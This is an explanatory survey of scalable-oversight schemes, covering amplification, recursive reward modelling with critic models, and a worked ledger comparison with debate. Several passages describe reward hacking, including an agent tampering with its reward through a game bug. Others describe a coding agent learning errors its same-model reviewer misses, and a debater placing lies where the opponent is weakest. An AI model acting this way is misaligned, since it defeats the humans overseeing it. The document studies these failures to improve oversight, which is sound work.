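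The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements. People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With arguments two levels deep, the system sorted 69% of the claims correctly. It accepted 11 claims, of which 10 were true, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Ought chose the cut-offs for these figures after seeing the data, and other settings lowered accuracy to 59% or 55%. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. The underlying problem was that judges disagreed widely about the same step.

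Some of the mistakes came from the splitting itself. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. A reader of the full review could work this out, partly because one character had graduated from college, but no single short quotation was enough to correct the impression.

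### Summarising whole books

OpenAI tried a version of amplification on a much larger task in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), training GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. The model could process only about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so a simple program cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book.

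People trained it at each level by writing summaries or choosing the better of two. They worked from the summaries one level down, so they didn't have to read the book. Collecting the same kind of data from people who had read it would have cost over 50 times as much per example. The project left out two parts of amplification. The program always split the text the same way, so neither a person nor the model had to work out how to divide the task. The researchers also didn't distil the result into one model that could read a book and summarise it directly.

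For the final test, two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. The best model scored 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 on just over 15%. Some human summaries also scored 5 or 6, but the model's were much worse on average and often read like lists of events.

The training results are less encouraging than the summaries. A model trained only on the opening section of each book (10 to 13 passages and the summary that combined them) did about as well as one trained on the entire tree. The last model trained on the entire tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Mistakes also built up from level to level. People compared each summary only with the text it was made from, so if a lower summary was wrong, the one above it could repeat the error and still get a good rating.

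A scene in *Pride and Prejudice* shows how these mistakes arise. A man asks for a character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he means for a dance. The model had only the passage, and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". Wu and colleagues thought that learning how to split the text might prevent some such errors. They were less hopeful about themes that build up slowly, such as growing resentment between two characters, where each sign is too small to be included in a chapter summary.

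### Language models that split their own work

When a problem is split into a chain of steps, the final answer depends on every step being correct. In an early test by the research group EleutherAI, GPT-3 was given arithmetic problems with nested brackets. Working step by step, it got 66% right at one level of nesting, against 15% when it answered directly. At three levels, it got 17% right, against less than 2%. Splitting the problems helped at every depth, but accuracy still fell sharply as the nesting increased.

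Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed that this collapse is avoidable when the steps are small enough. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Models that tried to write out the whole solution failed beyond about six disks. The researchers instead used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move, and repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of all the others. If a single call is right with probability p, and every wrong call gives the same wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

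1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

Suppose one call in a thousand is wrong. Without voting, a full run would contain about a thousand mistakes. If the winning answer must lead by two votes, the chance of a perfect run is about 35%, and with a lead of three it is 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three and got every move right. These figures assume that errors are independent, but they weren't entirely, since one move took 18 rounds of voting. The system also discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, because the reasoning behind them had often gone wrong.

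Every call in that experiment included the current position and the winning strategy, so it tested whether models can carry out a plan that somebody has already divided into steps. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how to find good divisions. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model do the dividing. Their system stores a long text outside the model, which writes code to search it, cut it up and call itself on the pieces. It can handle inputs more than ten times longer than the model could take in at once. Across four tasks with long texts, GPT-5 did better with this system than when it summarised earlier material to save space, by a median of 26%. The researchers also trained a small model, with 8 billion parameters, to work this way, and it beat the same model without that training by a median of 28%. Of the systems described here, this one is closest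 to the tree of questions in amplification, although no person takes part and the model still needs the tree when it answers.

Some of the benefit of teams may come from extra computation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with teams on questions that require linking several facts, giving both the same number of tokens for reasoning. A single agent matched or beat the teams. The paper's explanation is that a message passed between agents can lose information about the original material but can't add any. This result is compatible with amplification, which only needs the team to beat one copy and allows the team to use more computation.

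Amplification would have more trouble with tasks where splitting makes the work worse. In *When to Use Subagents* (2026), standard ways of dividing the work scored below a single agent on command-line tasks and on building software from a written description, where each part depends heavily on the others. Splitting appeared to help on research reports and everyday tasks. H could avoid the loss by passing the whole question to one copy of X, but X would then learn nothing new.

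Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, describe this as a trade-off. A single agent becomes less reliable as the material in front of it grows, while a team loses something each time one agent hands over to another. They measured both effects on the task of reconciling a ledger. Their model predicts that the two approaches do equally well at a task depth of 10, and that the team does better at depths of 20, 50 and 100. This suggests that long tasks benefit most from splitting, provided that each handover can be short and complete, which is probably true more often in bookkeeping than in writing a novel.

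### People inside the team

Most of these recent systems have no person in them, so they test the teamwork but not human oversight. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, included people. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts and answered them. People recruited online answered the parts where the model's confidence was low, about a fifth of the total, and the model combined the answers into a final one. The researchers used only questions that the model was unsure about.

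Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 18 on very hard academic questions and 10 on factual questions that called for a web search. It fell by 42 points on graduate-level science questions. These figures are imprecise because there were only 122 test questions across eight sets. Splitting the questions brought no gain on three sets about whether somebody was being deceptive, and the subquestions show why. Given a conversation about gardening, the model produced subquestions about the gardening advice. None of them asked whether the AI giving the advice was behaving suspiciously, so a person working on them would have had no chance to judge that.

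*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a system that turns a large task into a tree of small decisions and involves the user at every branch. The user only has to choose between options or rank them. The system carries these preferences forward to later branches, so a non-expert can guide the work without understanding all of it. The design draws on the 2018 amplification paper and the book summaries.

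A larger study found that this kind of help can make people less accurate on questions the model gets wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements on 3,957 questions of the sort that come up in overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is safe. Google's Gemini divided each task, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The most common answer among three people was right 62.5% of the time without this help and 64.5% with it. But on questions that Gemini got wrong by itself, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

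The comparison is observational, so the help may not explain the whole drop, but it could plausibly have contributed. On one of the eight sets of questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, and people mostly reviewed its answers instead of supplying their own. In amplification, if H accepts a wrong subanswer from X, the mistake can end up in the team's answer, and distillation then trains the next version of X on that answer.

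## Recursive reward modelling: trained helpers for the evaluator

In recursive reward modelling, a person judges finished work and leaves the agent to decide how to produce it. When the work becomes too hard to judge alone, the person gets help from agents that have already learned easier tasks. Leike and colleagues say this might be needed for work that is very technical, such as raw machine code; has too many parts to take in, such as a company's computer network; or has effects that appear late, such as adding a new gene to an ecosystem.

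### How the helpers are trained

The agents are A1, A2, A3 and so on, and training goes in steps:

1. The user judges A1's behaviour without help, and A1 learns from these judgements through a reward model, as the simulated robot learned its backflip.
2. A1 helps the user judge A2's behaviour. A reward model learns from these assisted judgements, and A2 trains on its scores.
3. A2 helps the user judge A3, and the process continues. At step k, A(k−1) is the helper and A(k) is the agent in training.

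Each agent except the last therefore trains for the job of helping to evaluate its successor.

The paper's main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Judging its work unaided would be slow, because the user would have to read a whole novel for each rating. Helpers could summarise the plot, check spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess how well the prose flows. Most educated people could do these jobs, even though few could write a good novel, so the user can train the helpers by judging their work directly. On other tasks, a helper might look up background information, summarise large amounts of data, interpret the new agent's internal workings or solve a sub-problem for the user.

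Leike and colleagues compare the scheme to a company in which managers only have to evaluate the people who report to them. Other teams help with those evaluations, and each manager's own rating depends on how the team performs. If everybody is competent, the company can do work that no single member could do or even evaluate. The user gives instructions at the top and can step in at any level below. But the user's share of the evaluation shrinks with every step, so it relies increasingly on helpers the user has come to trust.

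Training the agents one after another is easiest to explain, but training them together might work better, because each helper would practise on the work it will have to judge. The agents could be copies of one model.

Recursive reward modelling splits up only the evaluation, not the task. In amplification, the person would divide up the writing of the novel, whereas here the model decides how to write it. It could write the last chapter first, or use a method that no human author would think of, and the user would still judge only the result. Leike and colleagues thought that teaching a model to reason as an expert does might make the model easier to understand and trust, but might not be economically competitive with judging results.

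In the simplest version, an agent proposes a plan and one helper points out a weakness in it. The user rates the helper on whether the weakness is real, then rates the plan with that weakness in mind.

### The two assumptions

The scheme's first assumption is that a model can learn what a user wants accurately enough from data. In support, Leike and colleagues note that most people can work out what others want, and that machine learning has done well with concepts that are hard to define, such as the visual difference between a cat and a dog. The evidence they reproduce from nine Atari games is mixed. Reward models that had learned from human preferences followed the real score closely in some games, such as Beamrider and Q\*bert, and poorly in others, such as Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge.

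If this assumption fails, giving the user better help won't fix the problem. Even if the user judges every novel correctly, the reward model will learn something else from those judgements and train the agent on that. The helpers have the same weakness because they learn in the same way.

The scheme also depends on the assumption, discussed earlier, that checking work is often easier than producing it. For the recursion to work, helping to judge each new agent's work has to be a simpler and narrower task than doing that work. Otherwise the user would need a helper about as capable as the new agent, and training the helper would be no easier than training the agent.

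Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, give an example of how this could happen. Judging a proposed solution to climate change may raise complicated economic questions, and judging the answers to those may in turn require predicting the effects of climate change. The user's evaluation would then be circular, with no easier question to start from.

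### What can go wrong

Suppose helpers check a novel's plot, grammar and prose, but nobody checks whether the agent copied it from an existing book. Training then doesn't discourage copying, and will encourage it if copied novels get higher ratings. Leike and colleagues therefore say the evaluation has to cover everything that matters, because the agent may make worse whatever the evaluation leaves out.

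They suggest having one agent propose how to split the evaluation and another point out what the proposal omits. This could fail if both agents overlook the same thing. For example, the model that split up the gardening conversation in the experiment by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues didn't ask about suspicious behaviour, and a critic built on the same model might not have either. Their other suggestion is to judge the split by what later happens in the real world, but for something like a transit system that would take years.

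Helpers' errors may also accumulate. If a plot summary is wrong, the user may give the novel the wrong rating. An agent trained on that rating may pass on a larger error when it becomes a helper itself. Leike and colleagues leave open whether such errors would grow or fade. They hope to make the process correct itself by using several helpers together, or by training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. The case for trusting the whole series resembles a mathematical proof by induction. The user can trust A1, and each trustworthy agent makes it possible to train a trustworthy successor, provided that errors stay within bounds.

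The third danger is reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in how the reward is produced to earn more reward than the user intended. It may find behaviour that the reward model rates too highly, as in the Atari game with the frozen reward model. The paper calls this "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". An agent could also tamper with the reward directly. Super Mario World, for instance, has a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory raise its own score.

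The paper proposes several remedies:

- The user keeps giving feedback while the agent trains, and can correct the reward model when the agent starts to exploit it.
- Other agents search for weaknesses in the reward model, much as companies hire people to attack their own computer systems. The user reviews what they find and adds it to the training data.
- The reward model estimates how uncertain it is. In unfamiliar situations, the agent can then ask the user or act more cautiously.
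- Developers secure the software and hardware that produce the reward. They can also build agents that judge future plans by the current reward model, so that changing it would bring no benefit.

The first of these only works if the user can recognise the exploitation. On a hard task the user will need a helper for that, and work that fools the user could also fool the helper, especially if the helper is a copy of the agent in training. The paper acknowledges that the estimates of uncertainty were also too unreliable in 2018 for very unfamiliar inputs.

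### Critics that help people find flaws

To test the scheme fully, researchers would train a helper, have people use it to judge another agent, train that agent on their judgements and then use it as the next helper. Perhaps the closest attempt is OpenAI's book-summarising project, which Saunders and colleagues class as a variant of recursive reward modelling. In that project, people used the model's own lower-level summaries to help them judge its work.

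OpenAI's later experiments tested a single step in more detail. Saunders and colleagues trained a model to write critiques by imitating ones that people had written. Each critique identified a flaw in a summary of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. One summary gave the setting as a medieval kingdom but, according to the critique, left out that the kingdom was in a video game.

People then looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques to use, edit or ignore. With help, they reported about 50% more flaws. That number could be misleading if they accepted whatever the model suggested, so the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Readers found this flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The people who wrote these summaries judged 73% of the flaws reported without help to be valid, and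 71% of those reported with help. So the share of false reports barely changed, while the average number of valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary.

This is good evidence that critiques help, but the task was fairly easy. People needed at most about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. Even with help, they missed more than half of the hidden flaws, and most of the additional flaws they found were minor.

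The experiment also suggested that the model can detect some problems without describing them. This matters for any helper, because a user can't check a problem that the helper never mentions. Saunders and colleagues used the model to choose the better of two summaries, based either on its estimate of whether each summary had a flaw or on how severe people found the flaws in its critiques. The estimates led to better choices, and larger models didn't close the gap. But part of the gap may instead exist because the model recognised a particular writer's style and learned that this writer often makes mistakes.

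*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) moved to the harder task of reviewing computer code written by ChatGPT. Its critic, CriticGPT, was trained with RLHF instead of imitation. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, described them and then ranked critiques of the altered code. Because they knew about at least one real bug, they agreed more often about which critiques were better. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse. By a rough extrapolation, a bigger model would have needed about 30 times as much computation in pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, to get the same improvement on inserted bugs.

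CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors, who typically had five years of experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. The researchers also tested it on bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself. Contractors preferred reviews by a person with CriticGPT to reviews by a person alone about 60% of the time, and preferred CriticGPT's own reviews to a person's 63% of the time. The main benefit of keeping a person involved was that teams reported fewer trivial or imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did alone, though more than people did alone.

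McAleese and colleagues describe the rate of such false alarms as "still quite high". In their samples, at least one of CriticGPT's comments on a short encryption program described a bug that didn't exist. Longer lists of problems include more real bugs but also more imaginary ones. The researchers could adjust this balance, but they didn't know which setting would produce the best training data. To find out, they would have had to repeat the entire training process for each setting, which was too expensive.

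They also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor checked the answer with the help of the critique, and in 24% of cases found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison isn't quite even, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had already flagged. About three-quarters of CriticGPT's warnings did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

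The results were worse on difficult programming-contest problems. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions was correct, without running the code, and the critiques made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues suspected that the setup was uneven, because they had sampled many attempts to get a correct solution but used only one critique for each solution. The result matters because recursive reward modelling is meant for work that the evaluator struggles to judge, and the contest problems are closer to that.

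Neither project trained a new agent on the assisted judgements. McAleese and colleagues call critique "only the first step of recursive reward modeling" and warn that a critic with consistent biases could make training worse. OpenAI did intend to take the next step, and announced in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that it was starting to bring similar critics into its RLHF labelling. It also noted that people sometimes make labelling mistakes after a critic reports an imaginary bug.

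### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is hard to judge, someone can critique it in turn. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether each further level of critique makes judging easier. Their 32 participants, all with bachelor's degrees, first answered multiple-choice exam questions. At the next level, a participant read two people's answers and reasoning, then gave a verdict. One level higher, a participant also read two such critiques, and so on. The researchers repeated the experiment with answers and critiques from two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, using questions that most participants found too hard.

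| Whose work people judged | Answering alone | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people, maths | 66% | 83% | 91% | 94% |
| Other people, English | 49% | 58% | 61% | 67% |
| Smaller model, maths | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Larger model, maths | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| Smaller model, English | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| Larger model, English | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

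The figures are the share of final answers that were correct. A participant at the third level had six earlier pieces of work to draw on, so for a fairer comparison the researchers calculated how a vote among seven separate answers would score. The result was 86% in maths and 57% in English. So most of the improvement in maths came from the extra work. The critiques added about eight percentage points in maths, or five questions out of 64, and about ten points in English.

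Most of the benefit from the models' critiques came at the first level. In three of the four cases, people did worse at the third level than at the second, though only by a few questions. Their accuracy at the third level was never more than four points above that of the critiques they were reading.

Models mostly failed to improve on their first answers by criticising themselves. Wen and colleagues tested how well a medium-sized version of Qwen2.5 could compare two answers to hard questions. It reached the right answer 56% of the time when only one of the two was right, and about 1% of the time when both were wrong. If a critic nearly always accepts what both answers agree on, more levels of critique won't help much with a mistake they share. Much stronger models are now available and may do better.

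Evaluation in this study is recursive, but no model was trained on the verdicts. The study therefore tests whether a person can use several layers of help, but not whether helpers remain reliable when each one is trained on judgements that the previous one influenced.

### Graders inside the training loop

Some newer systems use a model's verdict directly as the reward, without a person making each judgement. This makes training much faster, but it removes the central part of the 2018 proposal, a human evaluator assisted by trained models.

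OpenAI uses automated checks of this kind when it trains models to write code, but it trains a separate reviewer for people to use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain why in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. Checks during training should catch as many errors as possible, even if they raise many false alarms, but programmers would soon ignore a reviewer that raised so many. A model trained too hard to satisfy an oversensitive check may also learn to write overly cautious or artificial code.

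The reviewer for people can read all of a project's code and run it, which CriticGPT could not. It comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. Using a small fraction of the computation that Codex had used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems that people had already confirmed.

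Codex and its reviewer use the same underlying model, so Codex might learn to produce errors that the reviewer misses. Trębacz and colleagues cannot measure this directly. They compare how often the reviewer's comments prove useful on AI-written and human-written code, and conclude that oversight has not meaningfully weakened. This is weak reassurance, because an error that both the reviewer and the programmer missed would not show up in either figure.

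Mathematical proofs are a popular subject for trained graders, since a proof can look convincing and still contain a subtle mistake. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a verifier model scores proofs, and another model learns to write proofs that earn high scores. The second model also has to grade its own work. At first it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier did not. The researchers therefore gave it a reward for the self-assessment that multiplies two numbers:

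reward for self-assessment = accuracy of the predicted score × quality of the written analysis

If both numbers run from 0 to 1, a perfect prediction with an analysis rated 0.2 gets a reward of only 0.2, so the model gets little reward for guessing the right score and inventing reasons for it.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) applies a similar idea to the verifier. A further model, the meta-verifier, rewards the verifier according to how well its analysis agrees with an expert's. To check a new proof, the finished system runs the verifier eight times and accepts the proof only if all eight checks do. If each check independently had a 30% chance of spotting a certain flaw, the eight together would spot it about 94% of the time. But if each check also had a 5% chance of rejecting a correct proof, the eight together would reject about a third of correct proofs. The complete system did substantially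 better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a measure that counts both kinds of error.

Both projects also check the checker, which gives them one more layer than CriticGPT. In *AdvancedMathBench*, the top layer still depends on human experts' judgement. Under recursive reward modelling, people would use the graders' analyses to decide the reward for each proof, which neither project has them do.

*RecurSE* (2026) removes outside judgements from the reward. A judge model decides whether a text meets a list of rules and explains its decisions. A copy of the same model then grades the explanations, and the judge trains on those grades. When both copies gave yes-or-no verdicts, the reward rose but the judge became no more accurate, much as in the Atari example of reward hacking. When the grading copy gave a numerical score instead, accuracy improved along with the reward. Updating the grading copy during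 training also worked better than freezing it, which fits the 2018 advice to keep updating the reward model. The training is recursive in the sense that a model learns from its own evaluations, but no person takes part in them.

*When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) examines the danger of accumulating errors, which it calls "scientific-judgment collapse". The researchers trained a small language model on reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, between 2018 and 2023. They mixed new reviews written by this model with the conference's official reviews from 2024, in different proportions, and trained a second reviewer on the results. They later added one more round. This setup is recursive, but each model learns by imitating reviews, and no user judges the first reviewer's work before the second one learns from it. Recursive reward modelling would include such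 a judgement at every step, but how much protection it would give depends on whether the user could still recognise a bad review.

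## One problem under all three schemes: where they differ and where they meet

An AI system claims that the 1,024 lines of a company's ledger add up to £51,300. Checking this by hand takes 1,023 additions, and the person supervising the system has time for only a few dozen. Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling each offer a way to check the total. AI systems do most of the adding in all three, but the schemes differ in the person's share of the work and in how a wrong total can go undetected.

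### The ledger in a debate

Alice defends the total and Bob disputes it. Irving and colleagues describe a game of this kind for counting prime numbers, and it carries over directly to a ledger:

1. Alice states one total for lines 1–512 and another for lines 513–1,024.
2. The judge checks that the two add up to £51,300.
3. Bob picks the half whose total he says is wrong.
4. Alice splits that half in two, and the game continues in the same way until a single line is left.
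5. The judge looks up that line. Alice wins if it shows the amount she stated, and Bob wins if it doesn't.

Halving 1,024 ten times leaves one line, so the judge does ten additions and looks up one line.

Suppose the true total is £51,200, with £25,000 in the first half and £26,200 in the second. Alice's two figures must add up to the £51,300 she claimed, so at least one of them must be wrong. She might give £25,000 and £26,300. Bob picks the second half, and the extra £100 must appear in one of the next two figures. After ten rounds, Alice is claiming that line 777 is £150 when it is £50. If her total had been right and she had given the true subtotals, Bob would have had no wrong half to pick.

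Bob needs to know the true subtotals, so he has to add up the ledger himself, but the judge never needs to look at more than three numbers at once. In theory, debate works just as well when the judge can follow only a few statements at a time, though Irving and colleagues thought people might make more mistakes that way.

Alice could also write out all 1,024 lines and 1,023 sums at the start. Bob then names one entry that he says is wrong, which takes only 11 bits, and the judge checks only that entry. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this method to work out how much a judge has to read. The method replaces ten rounds with one, but Alice has to write down 2,047 numbers.

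### The ledger in amplification

Amplification splits the sum into smaller sums instead of having a model defend a total. The person, H, asks one copy of the model X for the sum of lines 1–512 and another for the sum of lines 513–1,024, then adds the two answers. If each copy did the same with its own half, and so on down to single lines, there would be 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 calls, 1,023 to add two answers and 1,024 to look up a line.

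Training never runs this whole tree. As with the card shuffles, the questions the team can answer double in size at each stage. At the tenth stage the team adds up the whole ledger, and H has still done only one addition per question. Christiano and colleagues' wildcard-search task was a small version of this problem, with at most 64 entries, each worth −1, 0 or 1.

Christiano and colleagues say that the largest conceptual difference between amplification and debate is who answers the subquestions. In amplification, an independent copy of X answers them, having learned to match the team's answers, while in debate they are answered by one of the debaters, who has learned to defend a particular answer to the original question. The copy of X that adds up lines 513–1,024 has not been given the £51,300 figure, so it gains nothing by finding an extra £100, whereas Alice, as a debater, does.

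### The ledger in recursive reward modelling

In recursive reward modelling, an agent, A2, submits a total, and the person scores it with help from an earlier agent, A1. If A2 gives only the total, there is very little A1 can point out to the person. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for yes-or-no questions and suggest asking for an explanation as well. So the person might ask A2 for the totals of 32 blocks of 32 lines each, and ask A1 which block total is wrong.

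The person can train A1 without help, since checking one of its reports only means adding up 32 lines. To test whether A1 overlooks errors, the person could plant some, as OpenAI did when it trained CriticGPT. The person can then score A2 with 62 additions instead of 1,023. The first 31 check that the block totals add up to the claimed total, and the other 31 check the block that A1 named.

Splitting the ledger into blocks is only one way to divide the evaluation. A2 can add the lines in any order, or write a program to do it, as long as it can produce block totals that pass the check.

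### What a mistake costs

Suppose each of the 2,047 calls in the full amplification tree fails independently one time in a thousand, and nothing corrects the failures. If any failure spoils the result, the chance that the total is right is

0.999^2047 ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. To get the total right 95% of the time, each call could fail only about once in 40,000 times. The voting method from the Towers of Hanoi experiment would help a great deal. If each call is repeated until one answer leads by two votes, the 13% becomes about 99.8%.

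A trained model may also do better than the full tree, because learning from many examples tends to average out random errors. In the 2018 experiments, the algorithm standing in for H could return a question mark when it received inconsistent answers. That wouldn't help with a simple sum, where any two half-totals are consistent.

A debate has far fewer steps that can go wrong. If the judge makes a mistake in one check out of a thousand, all 11 checks will be right about 98.9% of the time. But the judge sees only one line of the ledger, so the result depends on Bob finding the error. If he picks a half that is correct, the rest of the debate misses the error and Alice wins with a false total. If he picks correctly 99% of the time, he will get all ten rounds right about 90% of the time, so the judge will accept about one false total in ten. Alice can also choose where to lie, and training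 will push her towards the places where Bob does worst. In recursive reward modelling, a helper that overlooks the block containing the error has the same effect.

If Bob couldn't add up the ledger at all, he would have to guess. The protocol by Li and colleagues lets him pick parts at random, which works well when a false conclusion requires many false parts. But one wrong line is enough to make an exact sum wrong. Bob would find that line in one debate out of 1,024 and would need about 3,000 debates to catch it 95% of the time, so reading the ledger would be quicker.

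Random checks without an opponent have the same weakness. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study protocols in which a single untrusted AI convinces a checker. They explain that if a result depends on every item being right, the checker may have to examine every item. An opponent who can locate errors is most useful in such cases, because a random sample would probably miss the errors.

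A wrong verdict does further damage when models learn from it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models debaters who don't know the judge's standards in advance and see only verdicts, never the true answers. It constructs problems on which debaters who work together can keep their mistakes to at most d if the judge is reliable. With k wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to k times d. In ordinary learning, where the learner sees the answer after each attempt, k wrong answers add about k mistakes plus a term that grows only with the square root of k. These are worst cases, but they suggest that a small share of bad verdicts could do disproportionate harm.

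All of these calculations treat mistakes as random. Suppose instead that the person has to decide whether each expense was a legitimate business cost, and wrongly accepts every consultancy fee. Neither voting nor a perfect Bob will fix that, because whenever a debate comes down to a consultancy fee, the judge accepts it.

Irving has since described debate and amplification as faster ways to evaluate one large computation, which someone could in principle carry out in full by following every branch. Their safety then depends on whether the full computation would be safe, even with small disturbances, and whether training produces something close to it. Systematic human bias can make the full computation unsafe, however well the training works. The UK AI Security Institute calls systematic human error a weak point for debate and has studied protocol changes that would partly protect against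 it.

### The schemes side by side

| | Debate | Amplification | Recursive reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition applies to | The disputed answer, along one path | The question | The evaluation of a finished answer |
| Who chooses the subquestions | Alice proposes a split and Bob picks a part | The person, and later a model that imitates them | The person, possibly with an agent's advice |
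| What participants learn to do | Beat the other debater | Match the team's answer | The agent: get a high score. The helper: give help that the person rates highly |
| Feedback | One verdict per game | A target answer for each question, at every level | A score for each finished piece of work, at every level |
| The person's task | Pick the winner | Split questions and combine answers | Score the work with the helper's report |
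| The person's work on the ledger | Ten additions and one line | One addition per question | 62 additions, with blocks of 32 |

Debate gives less detailed training feedback than amplification. A debater that loses after ten rounds receives only the final result, so it takes many games to learn which moves were bad. In amplification, every question about two lines, four lines or the whole ledger has its own target answer, though that answer is only as good as the team that produced it.

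Irving and colleagues considered giving feedback for each step of a debate by treating each round as a contest between a new Alice and a new Bob. The seventh Alice would then have no reason to defend a lie told by the second. But the judge would have to decide who did better in each round before the debate had finished, which can be much harder than judging the whole debate. In the ledger game, for example, the judge can't tell in round three whether Bob has picked the right half.

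### Turning one scheme into another

Irving and colleagues divide the work in amplification among a Questioner that produces subquestions, an Answerer that answers them, and a Checker that combines the results. The Answerer corresponds to a debater and the Checker to the judge, but the Questioner has no close counterpart in debate because it learns by imitating the subquestions that people ask.

If developers instead reward the Questioner for exposing inconsistencies in the Answerer's answers, amplification becomes more like debate. A Questioner that imitates people would always ask for both halves of the ledger, but one rewarded this way would learn which totals the Answerer tends to get wrong and ask about those, much as Bob does.

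Developers can also move debate towards amplification by training the debaters on statements people have written. Alice would learn from subtotals people stated, and Bob from objections people raised, before or alongside learning from wins and losses. This would make their arguments more like human ones, and perhaps easier to follow. It would also weaken one advantage of debate, that Bob may find objections no person would have thought of.

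Recursive reward modelling is close to amplification. Leike and colleagues describe it as iterated amplification with a reward model in place of supervised learning or imitation. Christiano and colleagues trained X to copy the team's answers in their experiments, but they suspected that in many important applications developers would make the same change, learning a reward function from the team and training X to maximise it.

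Amplification and recursive reward modelling can give the same result if the person works out the ledger's total with the helpers, then scores the agent by how close its total is. The agent does best by giving the team's answer, which is what X learns to do in amplification. But the person then has to solve the problem to score the agent, which removes the main advantage of recursive reward modelling. Checking 32 block totals is useful because it is easier than working out the total.

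Recursive reward modelling resembles a short debate if we change the helper's reward so that the helper, A1, is rewarded for finding the worst flaw in A2's work. A2 states its block totals, A1 names a block, and the person adds it up. If A2 wins when the block total is right and A1 wins when it is wrong, this is a zero-sum game with two moves. Leike and colleagues allow for this, and mention that the agents could be copies of one model playing an adversarial game. But the helper doesn't have to be an opponent. The person could also reward it for correctly reporting that the work has no flaws. Whether that is better depends on whether the check needs opposed incentives.

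Irving and colleagues call the equivalence between debate and amplification "far from exact". Still, most of the differences in the table are choices that a developer can make separately. For example, a team could train the Answerer with supervised learning and the Questioner with a zero-sum game.

### Why a short debate can do more than a short amplification

Suppose the question is which line of the ledger shows the largest amount. Alice says line 777, which shows £900. Bob names a line with a larger amount if there is one, and the judge compares the two. The debate takes only two statements, even if the ledger has a million lines.

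In amplification, an H who can compare only two amounts at a time has to find the largest by knockout tournament. Each half of the list has its own tournament, split in the same way, and the final compares the two winners. For 1,024 lines, this takes ten levels. Irving and colleagues make the same point with the example of choosing a vacation.

Debate is shorter here because Bob searches the whole ledger and reports only what he finds. H could also expose a wrong answer with a single subquestion, such as "Is line 412 larger than line 777?", but a person wouldn't know which of the 1,023 such questions to ask. This problem gets worse on tasks where finding a good subquestion would take superhuman skill. A Questioner that learns by competing with the Answerer could find one, and Irving and colleagues say amplification then does as well as debate.

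There is no such shortcut for the total, even in a debate. Alice can shorten the debate by splitting the ledger into more parts each round, but the judge then has more to add up. With four parts per round, the debate takes five rounds and 15 additions, while with 32 parts it takes two rounds and 62 additions. The judge also has to understand how Alice has divided the material, which is easy with numbered lines but harder if she is averaging over thousands of studies and has to explain which of them belong to a subset.

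A ledger is also an unusually favourable case for debate, because its entries combine by simple addition. Irving and colleagues say that following one disputed item works perfectly when considerations combine this simply, but they weren't sure that it gives the right outcome in general. For example, a judge can't use addition to check how a job candidate's strengths make up for their weaknesses.

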